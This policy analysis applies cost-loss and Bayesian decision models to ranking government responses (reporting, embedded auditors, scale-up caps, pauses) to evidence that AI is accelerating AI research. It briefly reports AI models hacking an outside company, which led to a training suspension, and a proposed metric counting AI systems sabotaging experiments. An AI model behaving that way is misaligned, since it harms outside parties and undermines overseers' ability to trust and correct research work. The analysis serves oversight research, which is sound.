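# Calibrating graded government responses to uncertain evidence of AI self-acceleration

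## Escalation ladders and the evidence of AI self-acceleration

An escalation ladder is a set of government measures, called rungs, ordered from least to most intrusive. The main candidates for responding to the automation of AI research are mandatory reporting, auditors embedded inside AI companies, a cap on how fast developers may scale up, and a pause in their work. All four address the worry that AI systems could do so much of the work of building AI that progress outruns anyone's ability to oversee it. Signs of this may well appear before anyone can tell whether they are genuine. A government that acts on a false sign gives up useful research and growth, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

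### How AI research could feed back on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that supply most of the evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. It studies a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody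 adds researchers or computing power ("compute"). An explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which is the kind that matters for policy, requires at least self-sustaining acceleration.

AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. They also estimate how large the workforce could be if AI systems had expert-level research ability and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 to do a researcher's eight-hour day of work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between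 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways that better AI can enlarge this workforce. Capability gains increase the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency gains let the same compute produce more research on tasks AI can already do, an effect similar to population growth.

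A loop of this kind can still fizzle out. Whether it does depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, *r*. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for effective research labour. Their model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ expresses how much additional labour adds to progress and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ exceeds β, which is to say if r = λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1 progress continues at a constant rate, and below 1 it fades.

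In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying parameters (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of advances at the present pace would take about five weeks.

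That projection rests on thin data. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values at which the loop dies away. The data also come from years when compute grew very fast, and some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them downward.

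Chan and colleagues examine four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, which *r* captures. The second is a shortage of compute or data. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Data may matter less for AI research than for biology, because an AI agent can change AI software and quickly see whether the change helped. The third friction is tasks that resist automation. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome them, but there are no measurements of which tasks will resist automation. The fourth is that some work takes time. A long training run can last three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly in the meantime. Chan and colleagues conclude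 that a coherent path to an explosion exists and that the evidence is consistent with it, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. At a July 2025 workshop summarised in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, experts disagreed about the likelihood of an explosion, and some regarded AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how far off the threshold is. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms exceeds 1: the return to research (the same ratio as *r*), the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms. They set the first term at 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity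 by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues base the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude, the company's AI model, made them four times as productive. Claude gained 16 points on the index over the same period, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and so conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough. They add that the loops appear to be strengthening, and that an average over more than a year will understate the latest gains.

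The conclusion is also sensitive to the first term. If *r* is 1.2 instead of 1, the required gain falls from 15% to about 13%. If *r* is 1.9, it falls to about 8%, which is below the 9% that the survey implies. The substitution is rough, because Ho and Whitfill counted research-paper authors, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' measure of effort includes compute. Even so, it shows that the inputs are uncertain enough to change the conclusion from "not yet" to "already".

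### Signals from inside the companies

Most of the observations that could narrow this uncertainty come from the companies themselves. The best known is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Code volume is a poor guide to research progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. People also still have to review the code, and review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

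Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, addresses the question more directly. It uses a six-level scale on which AI "collaborates" at level 3, "leads" under human supervision at level 4 and works with no human involvement at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was at level 5.

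The method warrants caution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Even perfect ratings would show who does the work but not how much faster it goes.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. OpenAI defined this milestone and measured its own progress towards it. A chart from the post, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending is an input to research, and it may rise because the tools have become much more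 useful or because staff have gained access to a more expensive model. Willison suspects that a new model arrived in late July.

Staff surveys have a different weakness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a survey cited in an Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Analysts also disagree about how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic claimed that doubling the pace of overall progress would take productivity gains about ten times larger than those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

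The most informative assessment so far is an outside one, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the change to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the range of the estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline already includes most of the faster growth that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates from April 2024.

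This finding goes further than Anthropic's own estimate from a few weeks earlier. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, a range that includes a doubling but does not establish one. Such estimates may differ partly because analysts have access to different data. Adding recent internal models to the public series raises one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, thezvi reports.

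METR's result is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, but much weaker evidence of an explosion. At twice the previous pace, two years of progress still take a year rather than a few months, and a single ratio cannot show whether each gain makes the next one larger. Progress should also appear first on well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, accelerate but the broader abilities on which the wider economy depends do not. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's own staff also disagreed on some points. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but wrote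 that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

### The rungs

**Mandatory reporting** is the least intrusive measure. It does not directly restrain anyone and is useful mainly for what officials learn from it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard indicators of how far automation has gone, how fast algorithms improve and how companies oversee their internal AI systems. They argue that current reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or fail to specify the indicators. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also finds no systematic reporting on how much research AI does or how much of the improvement in models comes from its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues could not find one basic figure that their threshold depends on, the share of research spending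 that goes to running AI systems as researchers.

**Embedded auditors** check such reports from inside the company. They might evaluate new systems before the company uses them internally, or supervise research continuously, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Anthropic has said it will take in evaluators from several organisations. Moving from a voluntary arrangement to a legal mandate would change who controls the evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. Auditors reporting confidentially to a government could pass on those details without publishing them.

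**A cap on scale-up** is the first step at which the state restricts the work itself. Chan and colleagues mention limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues. Any cap has to be defined by something measurable. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warns of drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn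 to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a much better automated researcher.

**A pause** temporarily halts the relevant work. It could apply to all frontier development or only to particular research workloads, which data centre operators would need the means to stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI voluntarily suspended some training in 2026 after its models hacked an outside company. A government pause would also bind competitors, so it depends on verification. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The drawbacks of a pause include delayed benefits, such as medical treatments, and the risk of abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government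 slow every company except a favoured one.

No study has estimated what these measures would cost or how much harm they would prevent. The table shows an illustrative ladder, with all numbers invented, for comparing decision rules on the same case. In the "dangerous state", an intelligence explosion will follow unless someone intervenes. *L* is the loss in that state if the government does nothing, set here at 1,000 units. Costs are in the same units.

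| Rung | Cost | Share of *L* averted in the dangerous state | Loss remaining in the dangerous state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No action | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Mandatory reporting | 1 | 5% | 950 |
| Embedded auditors | 5 | 20% | 800 |
| Cap on scale-up | 40 | 55% | 450 |
| Pause | 200 | 85% | 150 |

Each row gives the totals for a government that stops at that rung, so the rows should not be added together. Society bears the cost whether or not the danger is real, but benefits only if it is. If the dangerous state is absent, no action is best, because every other row has a cost and no benefit. If it is present, a pause is best, with a total of 350 (a cost of 200 plus a remaining loss of 150), against 490 for the cap and 1,000 for no action. The evidence of late 2026 does not settle which state holds. Research at one leading company has sped up, but nobody has shown whether the speed-up can sustain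 itself. A government therefore has to choose a rung when the probability of the dangerous state is somewhere between zero and one.

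## False alarms, missed warnings and threshold probabilities

A government choosing a level of response can raise a false alarm, by escalating when the dangerous state is absent, or miss a warning, by failing to escalate when it is present. With evidence of a given quality, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so the government must decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed warning. Meteorologists have long used a simple model for this kind of problem.

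### The cost-loss model

Suppose a council must decide whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs *C* whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the accidents cost *L*. When the probability of ice is *p*, gritting costs *C* for certain and doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Gritting is therefore the cheaper choice when *C* is less than *pL*, or

p > C/L

The ratio *C/L* is the threshold probability. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century and lists estimates of the ratio for real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. All are well below one half, so it often makes sense to act against something that will probably not happen. A council with a ratio of 0.125 should grit when the chance of ice is 20%,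 even though four out of five such nights will be free of ice.

In this version the action prevents the whole loss, which no rung of the AI ladder does. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, split the loss into a part that the action can prevent and a part that the user suffers either way. The unpreventable part is the same whatever the user does, so it drops out of the comparison. If a measure averts a share *e* of the loss, the preventable part is *eL*, and the measure is worth its cost when

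p > C/(eL)

On the illustrative ladder, a pause causes a loss of 200 and prevents 85% of a loss of 1,000, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability of the dangerous state exceeds 200/850, or about 24%.

### Thresholds for a ladder

However, the government should compare a pause with cheaper rungs, rather than with doing nothing. At a probability of 30%, the expected total is 300 for no action and 245 for a pause (its cost plus 30% of the remaining loss of 150). The cap on scale-up is better than either, at 175. A pause is better than the cap only if the extra expected loss it averts exceeds its extra cost.

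The same holds for each step. Moving from rung *k*−1 to rung *k* adds a cost of C_k − C_{k−1} and averts a further L(e_k − e_{k−1}) if the dangerous state is present. The step therefore pays when

p > (C_k − C_{k−1}) / (L(e_k − e_{k−1}))

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss averted in the dangerous state | Threshold probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No action to mandatory reporting | 1 | 50 | 2% |
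| Reporting to embedded auditors | 4 | 150 | 2.7% |
| Auditors to cap on scale-up | 35 | 350 | 10% |
| Cap to pause | 160 | 300 | 53% |

Taking no action is best at probabilities below 2%, reporting from 2% to 2.7%, auditors from 2.7% to 10%, the cap from 10% to 53%, and a pause above 53%. The last threshold is so high because a pause costs five times as much as the cap but averts only 300 units more.

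The thresholds in this table rise with each step. If they did not, one of the steps would never be the best choice. Suppose auditors cost 15 instead of 5. Moving from reporting to auditors would then lower the expected total only at probabilities above 14/150, or 9.3%, while moving from auditors to the cap would lower it above 25/350, or 7.1%. The cap would therefore be better than auditors at every probability where auditors were better than reporting. The same is true whenever auditors cost more than 12.7. A government that considered one step at a time, and stopped at the first that did not lower the expected total, could then stop too early. At a probability of 8.5% it would stay at reporting, although the cap has a lower expected total (78 against 82). It should instead drop auditors from the options and compare reporting with the cap directly, which gives a threshold of 39/500, or 7.8%.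 This calculation counts the harm that auditors avert but not the value of what they learn.

*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) also extends the cost-loss model to several tiers, but its tiers represent increasingly severe weather, such as strong wind, gales and storms. It uses one cost-loss ratio for all tiers and advises public warning services against giving each tier its own. That advice does not apply when the tiers are interventions. A pause here costs 200 times as much as reporting and averts only 17 times as much loss, so the two cannot sensibly share a threshold.

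### How much evidence each rung needs

A threshold gives the probability a government needs to reach. How much evidence it takes to get there depends on the starting point, or prior. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the dangerous state holds than if it does not. A 2% prior is odds of 1 to 49. The cap's 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9, so imposing the cap requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4. The pause's threshold is odds of 8 to 7, which requires a ratio of 56. Using auditors requires a ratio of only about 1.3, and reporting breaks even at the prior itself.

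METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding like this has a 90% chance of appearing in the dangerous state and a 40% chance otherwise. Its likelihood ratio is then 2.25, which raises the probability of the dangerous state from 2% to 4.4%, enough to justify auditors but not the cap. Some of the more dramatic figures may be even weaker evidence. AI could write most of a company's code whether or not the feedback loop can sustain itself, and an observation that is equally probable in both states has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. An observation with a 90% chance of appearing in the dangerous state would justify a pause by itself only if it had at most a 1.6% chance of appearing otherwise.

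These requirements depend heavily on the prior. Someone who starts at 5% needs a ratio of 2.1 for the cap and 22 for a pause, while someone who starts at 0.5% needs 22 for the cap and 227 for a pause. Two officials with different priors can therefore disagree about whether to act on a new measurement even if they interpret it the same way.

Signal detection theory arrives at the same requirement by a different route. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Mornings before rain usually look different from mornings before dry weather, but the two overlap, so the commuter needs a criterion for how threatening the sky must look before driving is the better choice. The optimal rule is to act when

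likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed warning)

Here *p* is the prior, and the cost of each error is how much more it costs than the right decision in the same state. For the step from auditors to the cap, a false alarm costs 35. A missed warning costs 315, because the government fails to avert a loss of 350 but saves the 35. The required ratio is 49 × 35/315, or 5.4 again.

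Signal detection theory adds an estimate of how often the alarm will be wrong. Suppose an indicator follows a bell curve in each state, with the same spread, and its average is two standard deviations higher in the dangerous state. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* illustrates the theory with curves of this shape. With a 2% prior, the best criterion for the cap is 1.85 standard deviations above the safe average. The indicator would exceed it in 56% of dangerous cases and 3.2% of safe ones. Since safe cases are 49 times as common, about 74% of the alarms would be false and lead to unnecessary caps, even if a government used the indicator perfectly. The criterion for a pause is much stricter, at 3.0 standard deviations, and only 16% of dangerous cases would reach it.

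### How to judge a warning system

Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, is a poor measure of a policy because it ignores how serious each error is. In the example, a government that never imposes a cap is right 98% of the time, and one that follows the best rule is right only 96% of the time. Yet if auditors are already in place, the rule lowers the expected total from 21 to 18.6, even though three out of four of the caps it imposes are unnecessary.

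In the 1880s, the meteorologist J. P. Finley published tornado forecasts that were more than 95% correct. Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996) that critics soon showed the percentage correct was the wrong measure. Tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster can score highly just by being right about the days without them. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, puts the forecasts' improvement over random chance at 36%. Their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate is 52%.

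Judging a system by its false alarms alone is no better, because a system that never warns has none. Adding a detection target does not necessarily solve the problem. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims for its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events and for no more than 40% of warnings to be false. Taggart and colleagues point out that if a forecaster is comfortably above the detection target late in the year but has issued too many false warnings, the best way to meet both targets is to stop warning unless a fire weather event is almost certain. A 40% ceiling on false alarms would have a similar effect on the cap. To meet that ceiling, the government would have to let its detection rate fall from 56% to about 23%, which would lose nearly half of the rule's saving.

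A system with many false alarms can be as good as one with few. Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of heavy-rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years, one automated and one that meteorologists had adjusted by hand. Under the warning rule they tested, the adjusted forecasts would have produced more false alarms than the automated ones (531 compared with 205) but missed fewer warning-level events (178 compared with 296). When Taggart and colleagues weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm and gave extra weight to very heavy rain, they found no statistically significant difference in overall performance.

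Richardson proposes measuring a forecast's value as the saving it produces, as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast. This share depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, how common the event is and the user's cost-loss ratio. In one test of rain forecasts five days ahead, users with a ratio of about 0.3 obtained up to 40% of the possible value, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 obtained none. The rungs of a response ladder also have different cost-loss ratios. The indicator in the example provides 38% of the possible value for the decision about the cap but only 8% for the decision about a pause. A government therefore has to evaluate a warning system separately for each rung that depends on it. None of these figures account for the credibility that later warnings may lose after false alarms.

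### Weak points in the model

The size of the loss, *L*, is the most obviously contested input. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether an explosion is possible and how risky it would be. Every threshold is inversely proportional to *L*, so doubling the loss to 2,000 halves the cap's threshold to 5%, and halving it to 500 raises the threshold to 20%. Engineers have the same difficulty even with far better data. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the best warning threshold depends heavily on the values that analysts assign to lives, reconstruction and traffic disruption, and the paper presents its own threshold as conditional on those values. A further problem is that extremely large values of *L* can justify costly action at tiny probabilities.

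Some losses are also hard to quantify, such as loss of life, an example Zhu and colleagues give. Richardson suggests asking decision-makers how they would choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then deriving a scale from their answers. This avoids putting a price on everything, but the scale then reflects the attitudes of whoever answers. Risk-averse people will act at a lower probability than *C/L*.

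The probability is just as uncertain. Zhu and colleagues describe how forecasters use past results to correct their probabilities. If an event occurs only 40% of the time when half of a set of computer forecasts predict it, forecasters relabel that signal as 40%. CAWCR notes that a threshold based on past performance can do worse in future if conditions change or the sample was too small. There is no sample of past intelligence explosions. A road authority can also justify the model by its average expense over many winters, but a government might have to decide about a pause only once. To use the model, the government has to accept expected loss as a guide to a single choice, a substantive assumption that the weather record cannot confirm.

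Measures may also backfire. If a measure makes the dangerous state worse, *e* is negative and no probability can justify it. A measure that will probably work but might backfire is harder to judge. Suppose a pause has an 80% chance of averting 85% of the loss as planned, and a 20% chance of driving research into secret or less careful hands and raising the loss by half. On average it averts 58% of the loss, only three percentage points more than the cap. Moving from the cap to a pause would then cost 160 to avert 30, so a pause would not be worthwhile even if the dangerous state were certain. A chance of backfiring just above 10% is enough to make this true. The pause is the measure most exposed to this problem because its advantage over the cap is modest relative to its cost.

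The ladder also assumes that a measure costs the same in both states. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner. If so, a pause may cost more in the dangerous state, because it would delay those benefits too. Richardson's general version of the model allows for this by subtracting the forgone benefits from the loss averted. If moving from the cap to a pause forgoes 100 units of benefits in the dangerous state, the threshold rises from 53% to 160/200, or 80%. At 140 units, it reaches 100%. The subtraction would double count these benefits if the estimate of *L* were already net of them.

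The user in Richardson's model bears both the cost of protection and the loss, but a government imposes costs on some people to reduce risks to others. A patient who would have been cured by an earlier treatment might reasonably set a much higher threshold than a healthy person. Taggart and colleagues accept that no warning service can maximise the benefit to every user when users differ. Adding everyone's costs together produces a single threshold, but this assumes that lower risk for many people can compensate for a treatment that arrives too late for one.

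Finally, rival states and companies react to policy, whereas weather does not react to a forecast. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Such reactions could raise or lower a threshold. If foreign developers keep working during a pause, and the pause therefore averts 80% of the loss instead of 85%, its threshold rises to 64%. If a verifiable pause reassures a rival that would otherwise have attacked, the pause averts more loss than the ladder assumes and its threshold falls.

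### Deciding with ranges

Nobody can give precise values for *C*, *L* or *e*, so it is more useful to look for conclusions that hold across the plausible values. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) takes this approach to forecasts, calculating their value over a range of cost-loss ratios. The table does something similar for the ladder, varying only *L*.

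| Step | Threshold if *L* = 500 | Threshold if *L* = 1,000 | Threshold if *L* = 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To mandatory reporting | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| To embedded auditors | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| To cap on scale-up | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| To pause | never | 53% | 27% |

If the loss lies anywhere in this range, a probability above 20% justifies at least the cap, and one below 5% does not. Between 5% and 20%, the decision about the cap depends on whose estimate of *L* the government accepts. A probability below 27% does not justify a pause. If all the costs could also be half or double the stated values, the cap's threshold could be anywhere from 2.5% to 40%, which leaves fewer probabilities at which the decision is clear.

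The order of the steps does not depend on the loss *L*, even though each threshold does. *L* cancels when one threshold is divided by another, so the cap's threshold is always five times that of reporting. Whether a rung is useless does not depend on *L* either. People who disagree widely about how bad an explosion would be can therefore still agree on which measures belong on the ladder and in what order to adopt them, provided they agree on the measures' relative costs and effects.

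Errors in those costs and effects can remove a rung, but some rungs take a much larger error to remove than others. The cap remains a rung unless it costs more than 110, nearly three times the stated figure, and auditors remain one up to about two and a half times their stated cost. Reporting is removed if it costs just over 1.25 instead of 1, because going straight to auditors would then be better. Removing it would make little difference, since the two rungs have almost equal expected totals at such low probabilities.

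Some disagreements about the probability don't affect which measure is best. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the cost-loss rule to deciding when an AI system's answer needs review, and shows that an error in the probability increases losses only when it changes the decision. With the original numbers, the cap is the best rung from 10% to 53%, so an analyst who believes the probability is 15% and one who believes it is 50% should choose the same measure. A disagreement between 8% and 12% would change the choice, because the two estimates fall on either side of the 10% threshold.

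## The value of information from cheap early steps

Mandatory reporting and embedded auditors prevent little harm by themselves, so the main argument for them is that the information they provide will help officials choose better among more burdensome responses. Decision theory can be used to calculate how much that information is worth.

### Pricing a measurement

Suppose the probability of the dangerous state is 6%. The expected total is 60 for no action, 58 for reporting, 53 for auditors, 67 for the cap and 209 for a pause. A government that can learn nothing more should therefore choose auditors.

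Suppose the government could find out for certain which state holds before choosing. In the dangerous state it would pause, and its losses would total 350. In the safe state it would do nothing and lose nothing. Its expected loss would be 6% of 350, or 21, compared with 53 without this information. The difference, 32, is the expected value of perfect information, and no measurement can be worth more than this to the decision.

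Real measurements are sometimes wrong. The expected value of sample information applies the same comparison to an imperfect test. It is the expected total of the best choice without the result, minus the expected total when the government chooses after seeing the result. For example, a test might detect the dangerous state 80% of the time (its sensitivity) and wrongly give a positive result in 10% of safe cases (its false-positive rate).

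| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of the dangerous state afterwards | Best rung | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Positive | 14.2% | 33.8% | Cap on scale-up | 192 |
| Negative | 85.8% | 1.4% | No action | 14 |

Weighting each result by its probability gives an expected total of 39.3. The test is therefore worth about 13.7 before subtracting its own cost. That value is 43% of the value of perfect information and nearly three times the cost of auditors. Most of the gain comes from positive results, so a cautious government that kept auditors in place after a negative result would still gain 11.8.

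A test is worth nothing if the government would choose the same rung whatever the result. A weaker test, with 60% sensitivity and a 40% false-positive rate, would move the probability from 6% to either 8.7% or 4.1%. Auditors are the best choice at any probability between 2.7% and 10%, so the government would choose them either way. At a prior of 10%, where auditors and the cap are equally good, the same test is worth 6.3.

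Even a test that moves the probability a long way can be worthless if it doesn't change which response is best. Starting from 30%, a test with 80% sensitivity and a 32% false-positive rate raises the probability to 52% if positive and lowers it to 11% if negative. The cap is the best rung at both figures.

Information is also worth much less if the government cannot act on a bad result. If it had no power to impose a cap or a pause, perfect information would be worth 4.7 instead of 32, and the 80% test would be worth 1.9 instead of 13.7.

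Cheap early steps are worth taking at lower probabilities of self-acceleration once the value of the information they provide is counted. The threshold for reporting was 2% when the calculation included only the harm that reporting averts. If reporting also supplied the 80% test at no extra cost, and the government escalated to auditors after a positive result, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. This lower figure rests on a generous assumption about what companies' reports can reveal.

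### Good's theorem

I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, proved in 1967 that a rational person should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Let P(s, e) be the probability that state *s* holds and the test gives result *e*, and let C(a, s) be the total cost of rung *a* in state *s*. The theorem then says that

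Σ_e min_a Σ_s P(s, e) C(a, s) ≤ min_a Σ_e Σ_s P(s, e) C(a, s)

On the left, the government picks the best rung for each result, while on the right it picks one rung for all of them. Picking separately cannot be worse, because the government could still pick the same rung each time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, make the same point about taxation, noting that if each American state has the tax regime that maximises its own residents' income, total income cannot be lower than under the best single national regime. The two sides are equal when no result would make another rung better than the one chosen in advance, which is why the weak test above was worth nothing.

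The proof assumes that gathering the evidence involves no expense, delay or missed opportunities, and that observing it does not change the states that determine how well each choice turns out. It also assumes that the person maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks to the proof's presuppositions to explain why.

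London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list several known failures of the theorem's guarantee. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires it. Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the guarantee can also fail when the choice of action affects the probability of the states. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing rules for how they should decide. The last failure matters here because few officials could honestly state a single probability for an intelligence explosion.

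Ahmed and Salow add a stranger counterexample. An unmarked clock has one hand and 60 possible positions, and a glance shows where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours even although the number is odd. The evidence favours the wrong answer at every other position too, so someone about to bet on odd or even should prefer not to look. The example relies on the disputed view that people may not know exactly what evidence they have received. An official who reads a number in a company's report knows which number it was, so this problem is less pressing for AI policy than the reactions of the companies.

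### Which reported figures could change a decision

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to replace AI companies' current disclosures, which CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases". The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and whether human oversight is keeping up. The paper is meant to help policymakers decide what reporting to require, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement and where to set regulatory thresholds.

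For governments, it recommends confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates, and names four promising metrics:

- how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, for example by sabotaging experiments
- how companies divide their compute among different activities
- what share of research spending goes on compute.

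The division of compute is probably the most useful of these for deciding about a cap. An increase in the AI systems a company runs internally, relative to those serving customers, would suggest growing automation rather than ordinary business growth. The figure would also help to supply the spending share that Cunningham and colleagues could not find, which could change their conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration. The share of spending on compute is harder to interpret, because it also rises when a company plans a larger training run or chips become more expensive. Industry-wide aggregates could also hide one company that was far ahead of the others.

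Frequent subversion attempts would suggest that an acceleration would be more dangerous if it came, though they are weak evidence of whether research will keep accelerating. They would therefore raise the loss *L* rather than the probability. This would lower every threshold on the ladder, so such a finding could justify the cap even if the estimated probability stayed the same.

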